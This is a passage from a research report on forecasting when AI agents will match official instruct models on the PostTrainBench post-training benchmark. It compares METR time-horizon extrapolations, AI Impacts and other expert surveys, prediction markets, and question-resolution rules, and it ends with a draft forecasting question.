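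The index is also uncertain. Epoch AI's interval for Opus 4.6 runs from 152.3 to 163.1, which is about nine months of progress at 14 points a year. The effect on a forecast should be smaller than nine months, because different models took many of the same tests and the errors in their index values are probably correlated. An index helps most with a model that nobody has yet run on PostTrainBench. As soon as Epoch AI publishes the model's index, a forecaster can use it to make a rough estimate of the model's PostTrainBench score, then adjust for how earlier models from the same company did.

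### Time horizons

A third route starts from how long tasks take people. METR finds that models' time horizons, usually given for a 50% success rate, have grown exponentially. If a model has a horizon of H₀ and horizons double every D days, the wait until a horizon of h is

D × log₂(h / H₀)

The doubling time depends on which years of data go into the fit. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (January 2026) gives 89 days for models since 2024 and 131 days for those since 2023, while the full series since 2019 gives about 196 days, often described as seven months. *Time Horizon 1.1* also lists a time horizon of 320 minutes for Opus 4.5.

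Reaching ten-hour tasks takes log₂(600 / 320), or 0.91, doublings from Opus 4.5's release on 24 November 2025. That is 81 days with the fastest doubling time and 178 with the slowest, and the gap is much wider for longer tasks.

| Length of task for a person | 89-day doubling | 131-day doubling | 196-day doubling |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 hours | February 2026 | March 2026 | May 2026 |
| 40 hours (a working week) | August 2026 | December 2026 | June 2027 |
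| 167 hours (a working month) | February 2027 | September 2027 | July 2028 |

The ten-hour row is the wrong one to use for PostTrainBench. Ten hours is the agent's time limit, and nobody has measured how long a skilled person would need to train models as good as the official ones. Opus 4.6 closed only 36% of the gap, even though METR put its horizon at about 12 hours.

The official models took teams far longer than ten hours, which suggests one of the later rows, although an agent that trains for a single exam skips most of that work. A guess of one week puts the crossing between August 2026 and June 2027, and a guess of one month gives dates up to thirteen months later. The range mostly reflects uncertainty about the task's length. Timing a few engineers on some of the benchmark's pairings would narrow it.

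The forecast date also depends on the chosen success rate. A model with a 50% success rate on ten-hour tasks fails half of them, and failures lower its PostTrainBench score, which is an average over all 28 pairings. Horizons for an 80% success rate are shorter and would give later dates.

In March 2026 METR issued a correction that lowered recent models' horizons by up to 20%. A 20% cut is about a third of a doubling and delays the dates in the table by one to two months. In May METR warned that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with its current tasks, and it estimated the horizon of an early version of Claude Mythos Preview only as "at least 16 hours". Rank and colleagues cite an earlier extrapolation of the trend by Kwa and colleagues (2025), in which AI systems would automate month-long software tasks within five years. Until METR has longer tasks, nobody can check whether horizons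 are still doubling at a week or more of human work, the lengths that matter most for the official models.

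## Surveys and forecasts by individuals

Curve fitting uses only past scores. A human forecaster can also consider whether developers will train agents for a benchmark, or whether its last few points are much harder than the first. Such judgments have a mixed record, and small changes in a question's wording can move the answers by decades.

### A question about fine-tuning

The survey question closest to PostTrainBench is about fine-tuning. In October 2023, AI Impacts, a research project on the future of AI, asked researchers when each of 39 tasks would become feasible for AI. One task, as worded in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024), was to "download and finetune an existing open source LLM, without more input from humans", given "a one-sentence description of the task". The result "must improve the performance of the LLM on some predetermined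 benchmark metric".

The combined forecast gave this task at least a 50% chance of being feasible by 2028. A task counted as feasible if one of the best-resourced AI labs could do it within a year, whether or not any lab would choose to. The survey had 2,778 respondents, but each saw only four of the tasks, so this forecast combines about 250 answers.

Agents have already met this milestone as worded. Claude Sonnet 4.5, released in September 2025, scored 9.9% on PostTrainBench, compared with 7.5% for the untrained models, so it must have improved at least one model on at least one test. Claude Opus 4.5's HumanEval run, described earlier, is a clearer case. Neither PostTrainBench's instructions nor its evaluation program tells the agent how to train the model, though a strict judge could object that the program is provided and that the instructions are longer than one sentence.

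The survey's definition of "feasible" makes the date even earlier. If a lab had such a system in September 2025, the task was feasible by about September 2024, a year after the survey. The early date doesn't prove the forecast was poor, because a 50% date assigns half the probability to earlier dates.

The milestone was also far easier than matching the official models. Any improvement counted, and an untrained model can gain several points just by learning the answer format. Two years after fine-tuning became feasible in this sense, the best agent still scored below the human baseline. Respondents to the same survey gave much later dates for two harder tasks. They expected AI to need 12 years to replicate a machine-learning paper from a leading conference, and 19 years to carry out a study and write such a paper itself.

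Forecasts of when a milestone becomes feasible also need adjusting before comparison with the date an agent's score reaches the human baseline. If an agent matches the baseline in November 2026, AI Impacts could say that the milestone was feasible a year earlier, while a question about the published score would resolve to November 2026.

AI Impacts published the latest edition of its survey, *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers*, in September 2026, but the researchers answered it in December 2024. That was nine months before the release of Sonnet 4.5, the oldest model in the PostTrainBench results discussed here, so the researchers made any forecasts of near-term milestones before those results existed.

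### Same event, different dates

AI Impacts' best-known survey question is about high-level machine intelligence, when machines can do every task better and more cheaply than people. The combined forecast gave this a 50% chance by 2060 in the 2022 survey, by 2047 in the 2023 survey and, as Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026) reports, by 2042 in the latest one. In the latest survey, researchers' combined date for machines being able to do every occupation was 2098.

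The two questions seem to describe nearly the same achievement, since occupations consist of tasks. Grace and colleagues say they do not know why the answers differ so much. One possible reason is that respondents considered four specific jobs, including surgeon and AI researcher, before answering the question about all occupations. Only the question about tasks included an instruction to assume that science would continue without major disruption.

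Forecasts also depend on whether the question asks for a number of years or a probability. AI Impacts asked half the respondents how many years it would take for a milestone to become 10%, 50% and 90% likely, and asked the other half how likely the milestone was within set numbers of years. In the raw answers about machine intelligence from the 2023 survey, listed in Adamczewski (2024), *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?*, people asked for a number of years typically put the 50% point 20 years away, while people asked about the next 20 years typically gave a probability of only 30%.

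In the peer-reviewed version of the 2023 survey paper, Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues found that respondents in 2016, 2022 and 2023 gave later forecasts when asked for probabilities at set dates than when asked for dates at set probabilities. Nobody knows which format is more accurate, so AI Impacts gives them equal weight. A survey on PostTrainBench could have the same problem. "When will agents have a 50% chance of matching the baseline?" might produce an earlier forecast than "How likely are agents to match it by June?"

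### Combining people who disagree

A single date from a survey also depends on how the organisers combine the answers. AI Impacts fits a smooth probability curve, called a gamma distribution, to each person's three answers and then averages the curves. If Fᵢ(t) is the probability that person i gives to the milestone arriving by time t, the combined forecast for n people is

F(t) = (F₁(t) + F₂(t) + … + Fₙ(t)) / n

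The published 50% date is the point where this average reaches 50%, which can happen even if no respondent gives a probability near 50% for that date. If half the respondents are almost sure that agents will reach the baseline by December and the other half are almost sure they won't, the average is about 50%. Adamczewski found a similar split in the answers about automating all occupations, where many people gave probabilities near zero for 2080 and 2100 and many others gave probabilities near one.

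Averaging the years instead would be worse. When asked how long it would take to reach a 50% chance that all occupations could be automated, respondents gave a median answer of 70 years, but the mean was about 784,000 years because a few people gave very large numbers. Adamczewski prefers the median of the individual curves, though he has little confidence that it is better than AI Impacts' method. He is much more confident that a published forecast should show the range of opinion.

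When he combined the questions about tasks and occupations, the median expert gave full automation a 20% chance by 2048, but a quarter of the experts gave it less than 1% and another quarter more than 60%. A larger survey would measure the median more precisely but would not reduce this disagreement.

### Who answers

AI Impacts' *2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2023) drew its respondents from authors at six machine-learning venues, who were contacted by email. The organisers first tried the survey on two groups of about a thousand people, one offered payment and one not, and then offered everyone $50. Of those with working addresses, 15% took part. Grace and colleagues estimate that the survey took a median of 16 minutes, so most respondents can't have spent long on a question about fine-tuning.

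They also compared a sample of respondents with a sample of people who didn't reply. Researchers in industry were 61% as likely to respond as the average person they contacted, and those with at least 1,000 citations were 69% as likely. Neither citations nor time in the field had a significant effect on when respondents expected machine intelligence, so the missing senior researchers are less likely to have biased the results by much.

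For post-training forecasts, the shortage of industry researchers among respondents may matter more. Portfolio reports that the latest edition had a 10% response rate and probably included too few people from the leading AI companies, which now publish less at these venues. Researchers at those companies do the most advanced post-training and see new agents before the public does. They may also be too optimistic about their own work, so including more of them might not make the forecasts more accurate.

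### A panel that answers repeatedly

AI Impacts invites a new set of authors each time, so results can differ between surveys because the respondents changed or because experts changed their minds. The Forecasting Research Institute avoids this problem by surveying the same group repeatedly. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025) describes monthly surveys of computer scientists, economists, technologists and members of the public. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) notes that repeated questions may separate real changes of view from noise and show which experts respond best to new evidence.

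The panel's median forecast for LiveCodeBench Pro, a test of competitive programming, was 14%, but AI models reached 33%. The institute has since said that recent benchmark results suggest its median expert substantially underestimates AI progress.

Portfolio reports that the public expected less progress than the experts in 71% of the panel's forecasts. The experts' median forecast was that generative AI would assist with 18% of US working hours by 2030, while the public's was 10%. But the median expert expected much less progress than the heads of the leading AI companies do.

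Some of the LEAP panel's questions have no measurable outcome, so the Forecasting Research Institute asks for a forecast of what the panel itself will say later. This led the institute to misreport one result. According to a comment under its *Introducing LEAP*, the institute had presented the result as a 23% chance of a scenario of rapid AI progress by 2030, when the experts had forecast that 23% of panelists would say the world most closely matched that scenario. The institute corrected the wording after the criticism.

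Someone who is certain that 23% of panelists will choose the rapid scenario should answer 23%, even if they think there is no chance that most of the panel will choose it. Forecasting a benchmark score avoids this problem, provided people agree which score counts.

### Benchmark forecasts for 2025

AI Digest, a website that explains AI progress, asked for forecasts that were easier to check. *AI 2025 Forecasts* (Dean and Lifland, 2025) reports on 421 people who responded between 30 November 2024 and 20 January 2025. In five of the questions, respondents predicted the best score on a benchmark at the end of 2025. RE-Bench, METR's set of research tasks, was the closest of these benchmarks to PostTrainBench.

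Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* compares the forecasts with the outcomes. Respondents could also give an 80% interval, a range they thought had an 80% chance of containing the result. The table also includes the forecasts for January 2026 that Pimpale and colleagues made by fitting curves (see the previous section).

| Benchmark | Best score when the survey opened | Survey median | Curve forecast | Outcome | 80% intervals that contained the outcome |
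|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench | 0.60 | 1.1 | 0.73 (simple harness) | 1.13 | 86.6% |
| SWE-bench Verified | 55% | 88% | 87% (best harness) | 80.9% | 87.0% |
| Cybench | 35% | 62% | 66% (best harness) | 82% | 70.0% |
| OSWorld | 24.5% | 60% | – | 72.6% | 85.8% |
| FrontierMath | 2% | 40% | – | 40.7% | 76.5% |

The median forecast was almost exactly right on RE-Bench and FrontierMath, too low on Cybench and OSWorld, and too high on SWE-bench Verified. On RE-Bench, the people surveyed were much more accurate than the fitted curve, although the curve was for agents in a simple harness. On the two benchmarks with a curve for the best harnesses, people and curves made similar errors in the same direction.

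Forecasters may have shared those errors because the causes were hard to see in the data. Epoch AI doubted that faulty questions had kept scores on SWE-bench Verified near 80%, because earlier analyses put their share at 5% to 10%. OpenAI later audited the benchmark and found a larger share, so models may have been unable to reach the forecast score of 88% without memorising answers.

The RE-Bench result is less precise than it looks because it comes from Gemini 3 Pro on five of the seven tasks, and other strong models might have scored higher. Some respondents forecast more than 1.82, the average of the highest scores thought possible on each task. Epoch AI suspects that they hadn't considered this limit, which would be the same mistake as extrapolating a linear trend past a benchmark's maximum score.

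As a group, respondents were about right in how uncertain they were about the five benchmarks: 81% of their intervals contained the outcome, against an intended 80%. Only about two in five respondents gave an interval, and these may have been the more careful forecasters. Intervals for the combined revenue of three AI companies contained the outcome only 58% of the time. The median revenue forecast was $16 billion a year, and the outcome was $30.4 billion.

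Unlike AI Impacts' sample, AI Digest's respondents came mainly through X and the site's newsletter, and half of them expected high-level machine intelligence by 2030. Those early dates don't seem to explain why the group did well in a year of fast progress. Respondents who expected it after 2030 scored slightly better on the benchmark questions, though the difference could be due to chance. The date by which someone expects human-level AI is therefore a poor guide to how well they will forecast next year's benchmark scores.

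The timing of the survey had a larger effect. OpenAI announced its o3 model while the survey was open, and the best reported score on FrontierMath rose from 2% to about 25%. Epoch AI found that the median forecast was around 30% below the final result before the announcement and around 10% above it afterwards. A PostTrainBench survey taken just before the release of Claude Opus 5.5 could have looked equally out of date a week later.

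AI Digest has run another survey for 2026. One of its questions on AI research is about OpenAI-Proof Q&A, a test based on technical problems that delayed OpenAI's own projects. These problems are closer to the daily work of an AI company than the tasks in RE-Bench, which each have a clear score to improve. Epoch AI points out that success on RE-Bench doesn't imply that AI can automate research.

### Forecasts by people close to the work

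Rank and colleagues informally forecast that agents would find it much harder to improve beyond about 30%. They gave no date or probability, so this forecast can't be scored the way AI Digest's forecasts can.

Progress so far has not slowed on the part of the gap that the benchmark's makers expected to be harder. Between the releases of Sonnet 4.5 and Claude Opus 4.8, about eight months apart, agents closed 55% of the gap between the untrained and the official models, or about 7% of the gap a month. In the next four months, Opus 5.5 raised the total closed from 61% to an estimated 89%, again about 7% a month. The makers may still have been right about the difficulty, since newer models were also more capable. Greater difficulty would have delayed the crossing only if it had grown faster than the agents' ability.

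Jack Clark of Anthropic has forecast when a much larger milestone might be reached: an AI system building its own successor with no human involvement. The Decoder reported in May 2026 that he put the chance of this at about 30% by 2027 and roughly 60% by the end of 2028. These estimates imply that if it hasn't happened by 2027, it has about a 43% chance of happening by the end of 2028.

Clark's guess that a system would pass 51.1% on PostTrainBench before the end of 2026 is compatible with those odds, because building a successor takes far more than training four small models for known benchmarks. Matching the human baseline would make his larger forecast somewhat more likely, but many other reasons to doubt it would remain.

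People also define automated AI research differently. The blog Planned Obsolescence (2026) defines it as the point when firing all the human technical staff would slow a leading AI company by 25% or less. Clark's definition requires that no people be involved. Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI* (2026) reports a poll of 103 researchers in which 26.2% thought that AI capable of improving itself with little human help already existed, while 35% thought it was 3 to 25 years away.

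*AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026) reports interviews with 25 people in the field. Most agreed that agents would improve at coding, mathematics and then AI development, but they disagreed about what would follow once agents could develop AI on their own. Seventeen of the 25 expected companies or governments to keep more of the systems with advanced research skills for internal use. If that happens, an agent inside a company could match the human baseline well before anyone publishes a score.

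### One forecaster's ten milestones

The blog *Planned Obsolescence* also made forecasts specific enough to check. In mid-January 2026, its author chose two tasks in each of five fields, giving AI about an 80% chance of doing the easier one by the end of the year and about a 20% chance of doing the harder one. *Hurtling through 2026*, posted on the blog in August, graded all ten forecasts.

| Field | Task with an 80% chance | Result by 13 August | Task with a 20% chance | Result by 13 August |
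|---|---|---|---|---|
| Playing games | Play Pokémon like a typical ten-year-old | Met | Match a top player with 50 hours' practice at Slay the Spire 2 | Not met |
| Logistics | Organise a child's birthday party | Unclear | Organise a wedding for 100 guests | Not met |
| Video | Make a fairly coherent four-minute film | Close | Make a longer film that resembles a festival entry | Not met |
| Game design | Make a basic two-hour visual novel | Probably met | Make a much better or longer text game | Not met |
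| Mathematics | Solve the hardest problem in the 2026 International Mathematical Olympiad | Met | Write a paper for a top journal or conference | Ambiguous |

Planned Obsolescence concludes that milestones were arriving 30% to 50% faster than expected. The number of completed tasks is weaker evidence for this than how clearly AI systems had passed some of the thresholds, including with perfect scores at the Olympiad. The January probabilities implied that about five of the ten tasks would be done by the end of the year, or three by mid-August if completions were spread evenly. By then, three or four were done, depending on whether the mathematics paper counts.

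The mathematics paper also shows how a forecast's wording can leave its resolution open to dispute. AI agents had solved more than a dozen open problems with proofs that software could check. Readers then objected that agents still couldn't explain their work well enough to write the paper alone. The author had mostly been thinking about the mathematics and considered the forecast beaten "in spirit", but an independent judge might have followed the wording and waited to resolve it.

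Such decisions are easier to skew when forecasters grade their own forecasts, and the author had help from two AI models whose outputs sometimes conflicted. The grades are still useful because the author explains each one and lists the failures. A separate January forecast of time horizons on software tasks already looked too low by early March.

### Whether past misses justify earlier dates

Forecasters have repeatedly been surprised by how fast AI progressed, which is an obvious reason to move today's forecasts earlier. Fine-tuning arrived well before the date by which it was given a 50% chance, the Forecasting Research Institute's experts underestimated progress on LiveCodeBench Pro, and successive AI Impacts surveys have given earlier dates for human-level AI.

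Over a longer period, researchers have not always moved their forecasts earlier. Grace and colleagues compared 18 tasks that AI Impacts had asked about since 2016 and found that the forecasts had moved later for 15 of them and earlier for three. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* describes a historical tendency to place general AI 15 to 25 years away. The latest AI Impacts date of 2042 was about 17 years away when the researchers answered, so the recent move towards earlier dates may partly reflect this tendency.

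The right correction also depends on what the forecast already includes. An expert who ignored recent scores in 2024 might reasonably move the date earlier after a miss. A line drawn through PostTrainBench scores from September 2026 already includes the fast progress that surprised people, so moving its crossing date earlier for the same reason would count that progress twice. The FrontierMath forecasts after o3 are an example of a sensible correction that went too far. Planned Obsolescence likewise warns against mechanically raising the odds of extreme milestones because easier ones came early, since tasks that are easy to specify also tend to be easier for AI.

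AI Digest's results give a rough idea of how large a correction could be. The ratio of the actual gain to the gain in the median forecast ranged from 0.8 on SWE-bench Verified to 1.7 on Cybench, with an average of 1.2. The version 1.2 line allowed six weeks for closing the remaining gap on PostTrainBench. Dividing that time by the average ratio would bring the crossing forward by about one week. The lowest ratio would delay it by almost two weeks, and the highest would bring it forward by two and a half. Five benchmarks from a single year are too few to choose between these corrections with much confidence.

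## How forecasting questions on these milestones are written

A survey records what people expected on the day they answered it. Forecasting platforms keep a question open for months, so the combined forecast can change after every new benchmark score. They also need detailed rules for how the question is settled, because forecasters gain or lose money or ranking points depending on the outcome.

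### How a price becomes a probability

Polymarket and Kalshi are prediction markets, where people trade shares for real money. A Yes share pays $1 if the event happens and nothing if it doesn't. Someone who gives the event a 60% chance expects each share to pay 60 cents on average, so buying looks profitable at 50 cents but not at 70. Buying pushes the price up and selling pushes it down, so in a busy market the price in cents is a rough guide to the percentage chance traders give the event.

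Traders set the prices on Polymarket. If one person offers 60 cents for a Yes share and another offers 40 cents for a No share, the platform turns their combined dollar into one share of each kind. Unmatched offers stay in a public list called the order book. The site displays the midpoint between the highest bid and the lowest asking price, so a bid of 34 cents and an asking price of 40 cents appear as 37%. If the two are more than 10 cents apart, the site shows the price of the last trade instead.

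A prediction market's displayed price means little when nobody has traded. Polymarket quoted 33 cents for a Yes share on whether an AI model would reach a score of 1600 in mathematics, but there had been no trades. The highest bid was 6 cents and the lowest asking price was 59 cents, so the quote was apparently the midpoint, 32.5 cents, rounded up. Those orders are consistent with any probability between 6% and 59%.

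Most of the money on these platforms goes to other subjects. According to Astral Codex Ten's *Mantic Monday*, a blog column on prediction markets, sport makes up 81% of Kalshi's monthly volume and 37% of Polymarket's. The column also mentions a $686,000 market on how often Elon Musk would post in one week. A distant deadline also discourages traders, because their money could earn interest elsewhere. At 4% annual interest, a dollar received in two years is worth about 92 cents today, so even a Yes share that is certain to pay out could trade at 92 cents unless the platform pays interest.

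Manifold uses play money called mana (Ṁ). A program on the site is always ready to trade and raises the price after each purchase, so every question has a price even if hardly anyone has traded. Manifold's question *Will a multi-agent AI system publicly outperform a solo frontier model* stood at 89% with three traders and Ṁ189 in total volume. One trader, apparently a bot, seems to have moved it there from 82% with a purchase of Ṁ81. Manifold gives new users Ṁ1,000, so almost anyone could have moved the price as far.

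Metaculus forecasters enter their own probabilities without buying shares or staking money, and Metaculus publishes the median, giving more weight to recent forecasts. Forecasters compete for accuracy rankings and, in some tournaments, cash prizes, according to Metaculus' *Less Noise, More Truth*. Because nobody has to tie up money, answering a question about 2029 costs no more than answering one about next month.

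A pooled forecast with few contributors can also move because one of them withdraws. In an example on the Metaculus help page, three people forecast 80%, 60% and 20%, which gives a median of 60%. When the person at 60% withdraws, the median drops to 50%, although nobody has changed their mind. With hundreds of forecasters, one withdrawal would barely move the median.

### The closest existing questions

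Web searches found no question on Manifold, Polymarket or Metaculus about PostTrainBench or any other post-training benchmark. A small one may still exist, particularly on Kalshi, which the searches did not cover separately. This report therefore has no prices to compare with the trend lines and survey answers.

The most similar question on Metaculus, part of its *AI 2025 Forecasting Survey*, asked for the best score on the original seven RE-Bench tasks by the end of 2025. The pooled forecast was 1.01, close to the eventual score of 1.13. But only three people had answered, and the forecast had moved by about 0.2 in a week.

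The closest Manifold question to these milestones is *What will be the best OpenAI-Proof Q&A score by Dec 31, 2026*, which covers the test of OpenAI's own technical problems and had 15 traders in May 2026. It comes from the 2026 survey that AI Digest ran with the AI Futures Project, a group that forecasts AI progress. A second market, *End of pre-training era for language models*, is about whether developers will use more computing power to fine-tune a model than to pre-train it. It covers post-training but not agents.

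### What the rules have to settle

Metaculus compares resolution criteria to a legal contract. If two people read the rules carefully and reach different reasonable interpretations, one of them will get a poor score through no fault of their own. Even ordinary words can cause this problem. Rethink Priorities' *Types of specification problems in forecasting* describes a 2016 bet about restaurants selling food made from cultured animal products for under $100. Near the end of 2021, it was unclear what counted as a restaurant or as "regularly" selling something, and the two sides needed an arbiter.

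A question should first define the event. A Metaculus checklist for new questions warns against a headline that is broader or narrower than the rules below it. The multi-agent market has this problem because its headline refers to a "live benchmark", while its rules accept any "recognized" benchmark and name four in brackets. The trader who bought at 82% relied mainly on results from two unlisted benchmarks, CyberGym and AIME 2025. A strict judge could treat the four names as a complete list and reject both.

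The threshold can be a fixed number or a baseline that changes with the benchmark. A fixed number is easy to check but can go out of date. A question written in July 2026 would probably have used 51.1%. An agent that scored 49% on version 1.2 would then have missed the threshold even though it beat the official models' estimated 48.4%. A changing baseline avoids this, but forecasters can't know exactly what score an agent will need.

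The benchmark version also matters. If OpenAI changes the set of problems, Manifold's OpenAI-Proof market uses the latest official version. The question can then still be resolved, but a harder version could set scores back by a year, and an easier one could raise them.

The rules must also name whose results count. Two questions on Humanity's Last Exam, a test covering more than 100 subjects, use different leaderboards. Manifold's *What will be the best AI performance on Humanity's Last Exam* uses Scale AI's, while Good Judgment Open's *What will be a model's highest score as of 18 December 2026* (2026) uses the Center for AI Safety's. If the two leaderboards test different models or settings, their best scores could differ. The OpenAI-Proof market accepts the "best reported performance" without naming who must report it. That may work for a test built from OpenAI's internal problems, but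 developers' scores on PostTrainBench have differed from the benchmark team's by about five points.

The OpenAI-Proof market has unusually detailed rules on harnesses and budgets. It allows any tools and harness that give the AI system no systematic advantage over people. It bars PASS@k, in which a system produces several answers and a grader with access to the solutions keeps the best. The reason for the ban is that engineers with a real problem have no such grader.

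The AI system's computing power also may not cost more than the wages of people doing the same work. To estimate those wages, the judge ranks the problems by what people would charge to solve them, and counts the system's successes as if they were the cheapest problems. Suppose four problems would cost $1,000, $2,000, $4,000 and $10,000, and the system solves two. The two cheapest cost $3,000 in total. Each of the two unsolved problems adds $2,000, the higher of those two costs, so the limit is $7,000.

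A rule like this would be too lenient for PostTrainBench. An engineer paid $100 an hour to spend ten hours on each of the 28 pairings would earn $28,000. Rank and colleagues put the price of an H100 at $2.50 to $3 an hour, so the roughly 4,000 GPU-hours that Locus used on PostTrainBench+ would cost $10,000 to $12,000 before model charges. That run could pass a cost test even though it exceeded the benchmark's main limit.

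Some questions count only public models, which can exclude the system that reaches the milestone first. Manifold's *Will an AI get gold on any International Math Olympiad* grew out of a disagreement between two AI safety researchers, Eliezer Yudkowsky and Paul Christiano. Yudkowsky objected to a proposed condition that the system be open source before the first day of the contest, calling it a "foolish little real-world obstacle" that could prevent a Yes even if the technical ability existed. The market instead resolves to Yes if either man acknowledges that an AI has succeeded, which avoids the obstacle but makes traders depend on the two men's willingness to concede.

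A deadline can apply to the model's release, the test run or the publication of the score. Good Judgment Open checks its leaderboard at about 5 p.m. Eastern Time on the last day, so a score posted that evening is too late. The judge of the OpenAI-Proof market may count a model released in 2026 but tested afterwards, provided the late test gave it no unfair advantage, such as a harness that did not exist in 2026. AI Futures Project's *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026* set a deadline of "end of day anywhere on Earth", and readers disagreed in the comments about which time zone that meant.

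Scores can also change after publication. The OpenAI-Proof rules let the judge adjust or reject a score if contamination substantially raised it, but set no date after which the result is final. Metaculus can correct a resolution that was wrong given the information available at the time. Its rules also let it resolve a question on a first result and resolve it again if the final result differs.

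### When nobody publishes a result

Benchmarks often stop being useful before a question about them closes. OpenAI announced in *Why we no longer evaluate SWE-bench Verified* that it had stopped using that benchmark. A question that relied only on OpenAI's future scores would then have had no data to resolve it.

Question writers plan for missing results in several ways. The OpenAI-Proof market resolves as ambiguous if nobody publishes a result in 2026. Manifold's *Before 2027, will OpenAI release a frontier model*, a question about wrong answers on a trivia test, relies mainly on OpenAI's figures but accepts outside ones if the company stops using the test. The pre-training market allows an extra year for the facts to emerge before it cancels all bets. By default, Metaculus looks for an equivalent source when the named one disappears.

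Jacob Pfau chose a more unusual fallback for Manifold's *Will pre-2026 AI out-forecast the Metaculus community*. If no AI system had beaten the community's forecasts, and no negative result had appeared in the last quarter of 2025, the market would settle at Pfau's own probability that an existing system could do it. He later specified that the system would have to beat the community on average over all yes/no questions, after fine-tuning and up to four months of one engineer's time. If Pfau's probability were 70%, each Yes share would pay 70% of its full value.

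This changes what the price means. Suppose a trader sees a 20% chance of a public success, a 30% chance of a negative result and a 50% chance that nobody runs a proper test, and expects Pfau to settle at 60% in that case. A Yes share is then worth

0.20 + 0.50 × 0.60 = 0.50

In December 2025 the market was at 51%, with 50 traders. That price would have been consistent with only a one-in-five chance that an AI system would publicly beat the community. One trader bought No because they thought success was possible in principle but uncertain in practice, even though the fallback pays out based on whether success is possible in principle.

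To make the arrangement fair, Pfau promised not to trade, proposed clarifications in the comments and gave people a week to object. When a promising research paper on AI forecasting came out, he wrote that he regretted the promise. That shows why it was needed, since a judge who can trade has a reason to change his mind when it would profit him. Eli Lifland, who has the final say on the OpenAI-Proof market, faced a similar conflict in the 2025 survey, where he made the resolution decisions. He addressed it by staying anonymous on the leaderboard.

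### Yes/no, score-band and date questions

A yes/no question is the easiest to trade and explain, but it gives only one point on the forecast curve. For the made-up forecast from the start of the report, a question with a fifteen-month deadline would record only the 50% chance of a crossing by then. Several questions with different deadlines would recover more of the curve, but different groups of people might answer them and give inconsistent results, such as 40% by June and 35% by September.

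Score bands show how close agents are likely to get by a given date. In May, prices in the OpenAI-Proof market were as follows.

| Best score in 2026 | Price |
|---|---|
| Below 10% | 6% |
| 10–20% | 9% |
| 20–30% | 16% |
| 30–40% | 20% |
| 40–50% | 17% |
| 50–60% | 12% |
| 60–70% | 7% |
| 70–80% | 6% |
| 80–90% | 3% |
| 90% or more | 2% |

The median is just under 40%, and the last five rows add up to about a 30% chance that the score will be at least 50%. The rules need to state that a score exactly on a boundary belongs to the higher band, because developers often publish round numbers.

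Ten-point bands would work badly for PostTrainBench because the 40–50% band contains both Claude Opus 5.5's score of 43.8% and the estimated baseline of 48.4%. The price of that band would not show whether traders expected an agent to cross the baseline. The bands would need a boundary at the baseline, and the PostTrainBench team may still revise the baseline.

In a date question, forecasters predict the crossing date directly. On Metaculus, they spread their probability over a range of dates and can leave some beyond the end of the range. With a three-year range, the made-up forecast would put 85% inside the range and leave 15% for a later crossing or none at all. The main drawback is that the question may stay open for years, during which the benchmark can change several times.

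Metaculus also offers conditional questions, which help forecasters predict the agents' progress separately from whether the benchmark will still be updated. A question writer could ask whether an agent will match the official models in 2027 if the team publishes any new scores that year. If the team publishes none, Metaculus cancels the question and nobody gains or loses points.

### A draft question on PostTrainBench

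The draft below is a date question, because a crossing looks possible within months but could also take much longer.

> On what date will the PostTrainBench leaderboard first show an AI agent matching the official instruct models? The answer is the first day the team's public leaderboard shows an agent with a combined score at least equal to that of the official models on the same version.

This wording prevents arguments over whether to use the date of the model's release, the test run or the published score. These dates can be weeks apart, as they were for Claude Opus 4.6. Naming the leaderboard in the headline also makes clear that a company's private success does not count until it appears there.

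> The official models' score is the one on the leaderboard that day. If the leaderboard has no such score for version 1.2, the threshold is 48.4%. Published scores are used without further rounding.

Without this clause, some forecasters would use 51.1% and others the lower estimate. The clause also covers later corrections. If the team lowers the official models' score to 47% when an agent has already scored 47.5%, the crossing is dated to the day of the correction. A crossing still counts if the team later raises the official models' score.

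> Version 1.2 counts. If the team stops adding agents to it, the next version the team adds agents to replaces it, as long as that version keeps the limit of ten hours on one H100.

This stops people from choosing whichever version gives the answer they want. The unattributed 49.3% for Opus 5.5 on version 1.1 would not count, even though it exceeds the threshold for version 1.2. Locus's result on PostTrainBench+ would not count either.

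> The team must have measured the score itself or stated publicly that it verified an outside result under the same rules. The score must be an average over at least three complete sets of runs, including failed and penalised runs.

The first sentence rules out figures that only the developer has checked. The second makes a lucky crossing much less likely and stops a developer from submitting only its best attempt.

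> Any harness counts if the benchmark's rules allow it. A person may not give the agent instructions after the run starts, even to tell it to continue.

Without this clause, forecasters would disagree about whether systems such as Locus and the team's reprompted entries count. Under the clause, harnesses count even if people have written detailed training recipes into them. Some forecasters will dislike that, but a judge would struggle to decide how much human advice is too much.

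> The model does not have to be available to the public. The leaderboard must name its developer.

This avoids the obstacle that Yudkowsky complained about, and it lets a company's internal agent count once its score is on the leaderboard.

> If the team withdraws the score within 90 days, or lowers it below the threshold that applied on the first day, that score does not count. Later changes do not affect the answer.

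A shorter waiting period could miss a serious correction. The stricter audit that lowered Claude Opus 4.8's score, for example, came two months after the model's release. An unlimited period would leave the question open to dispute for years.

> Dates are in Coordinated Universal Time. If no qualifying score appears by 31 December 2028, the answer is "after 31 December 2028". If a qualifying score appeared before the question opened, the question is cancelled.

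The final sentence covers the possibility that the event has already happened without the author noticing. Metaculus once asked whether Facebook would add a feature that already existed, and had to resolve the question as ambiguous. Because of the 90-day check, this question might not resolve until the end of March 2029 if a score is published on the last day.

> If the leaderboard goes offline, an archived copy or Epoch AI's copy of the results may replace it. If the team adds no new agent to any version for twelve months, the question is cancelled.

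Epoch AI's copy can preserve a result but can't confirm one. Cancelling the question if the benchmark is abandoned prevents a dispute over whether that means "not yet" or "never". It also makes the forecast conditional on the benchmark continuing, so anyone who wants the overall chance of a published crossing must lower the forecast to allow for the benchmark ending early.

Three named people settle any remaining dispute by majority vote and publish their reasons. None of them has a forecast on the question or works for an AI developer.

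Metaculus uses similar resolution councils for questions it considers especially important. A council can't foresee every problem either, but forecasters know in advance who will resolve the question and that its members have nothing to gain from the outcome.

### Precision and meaning

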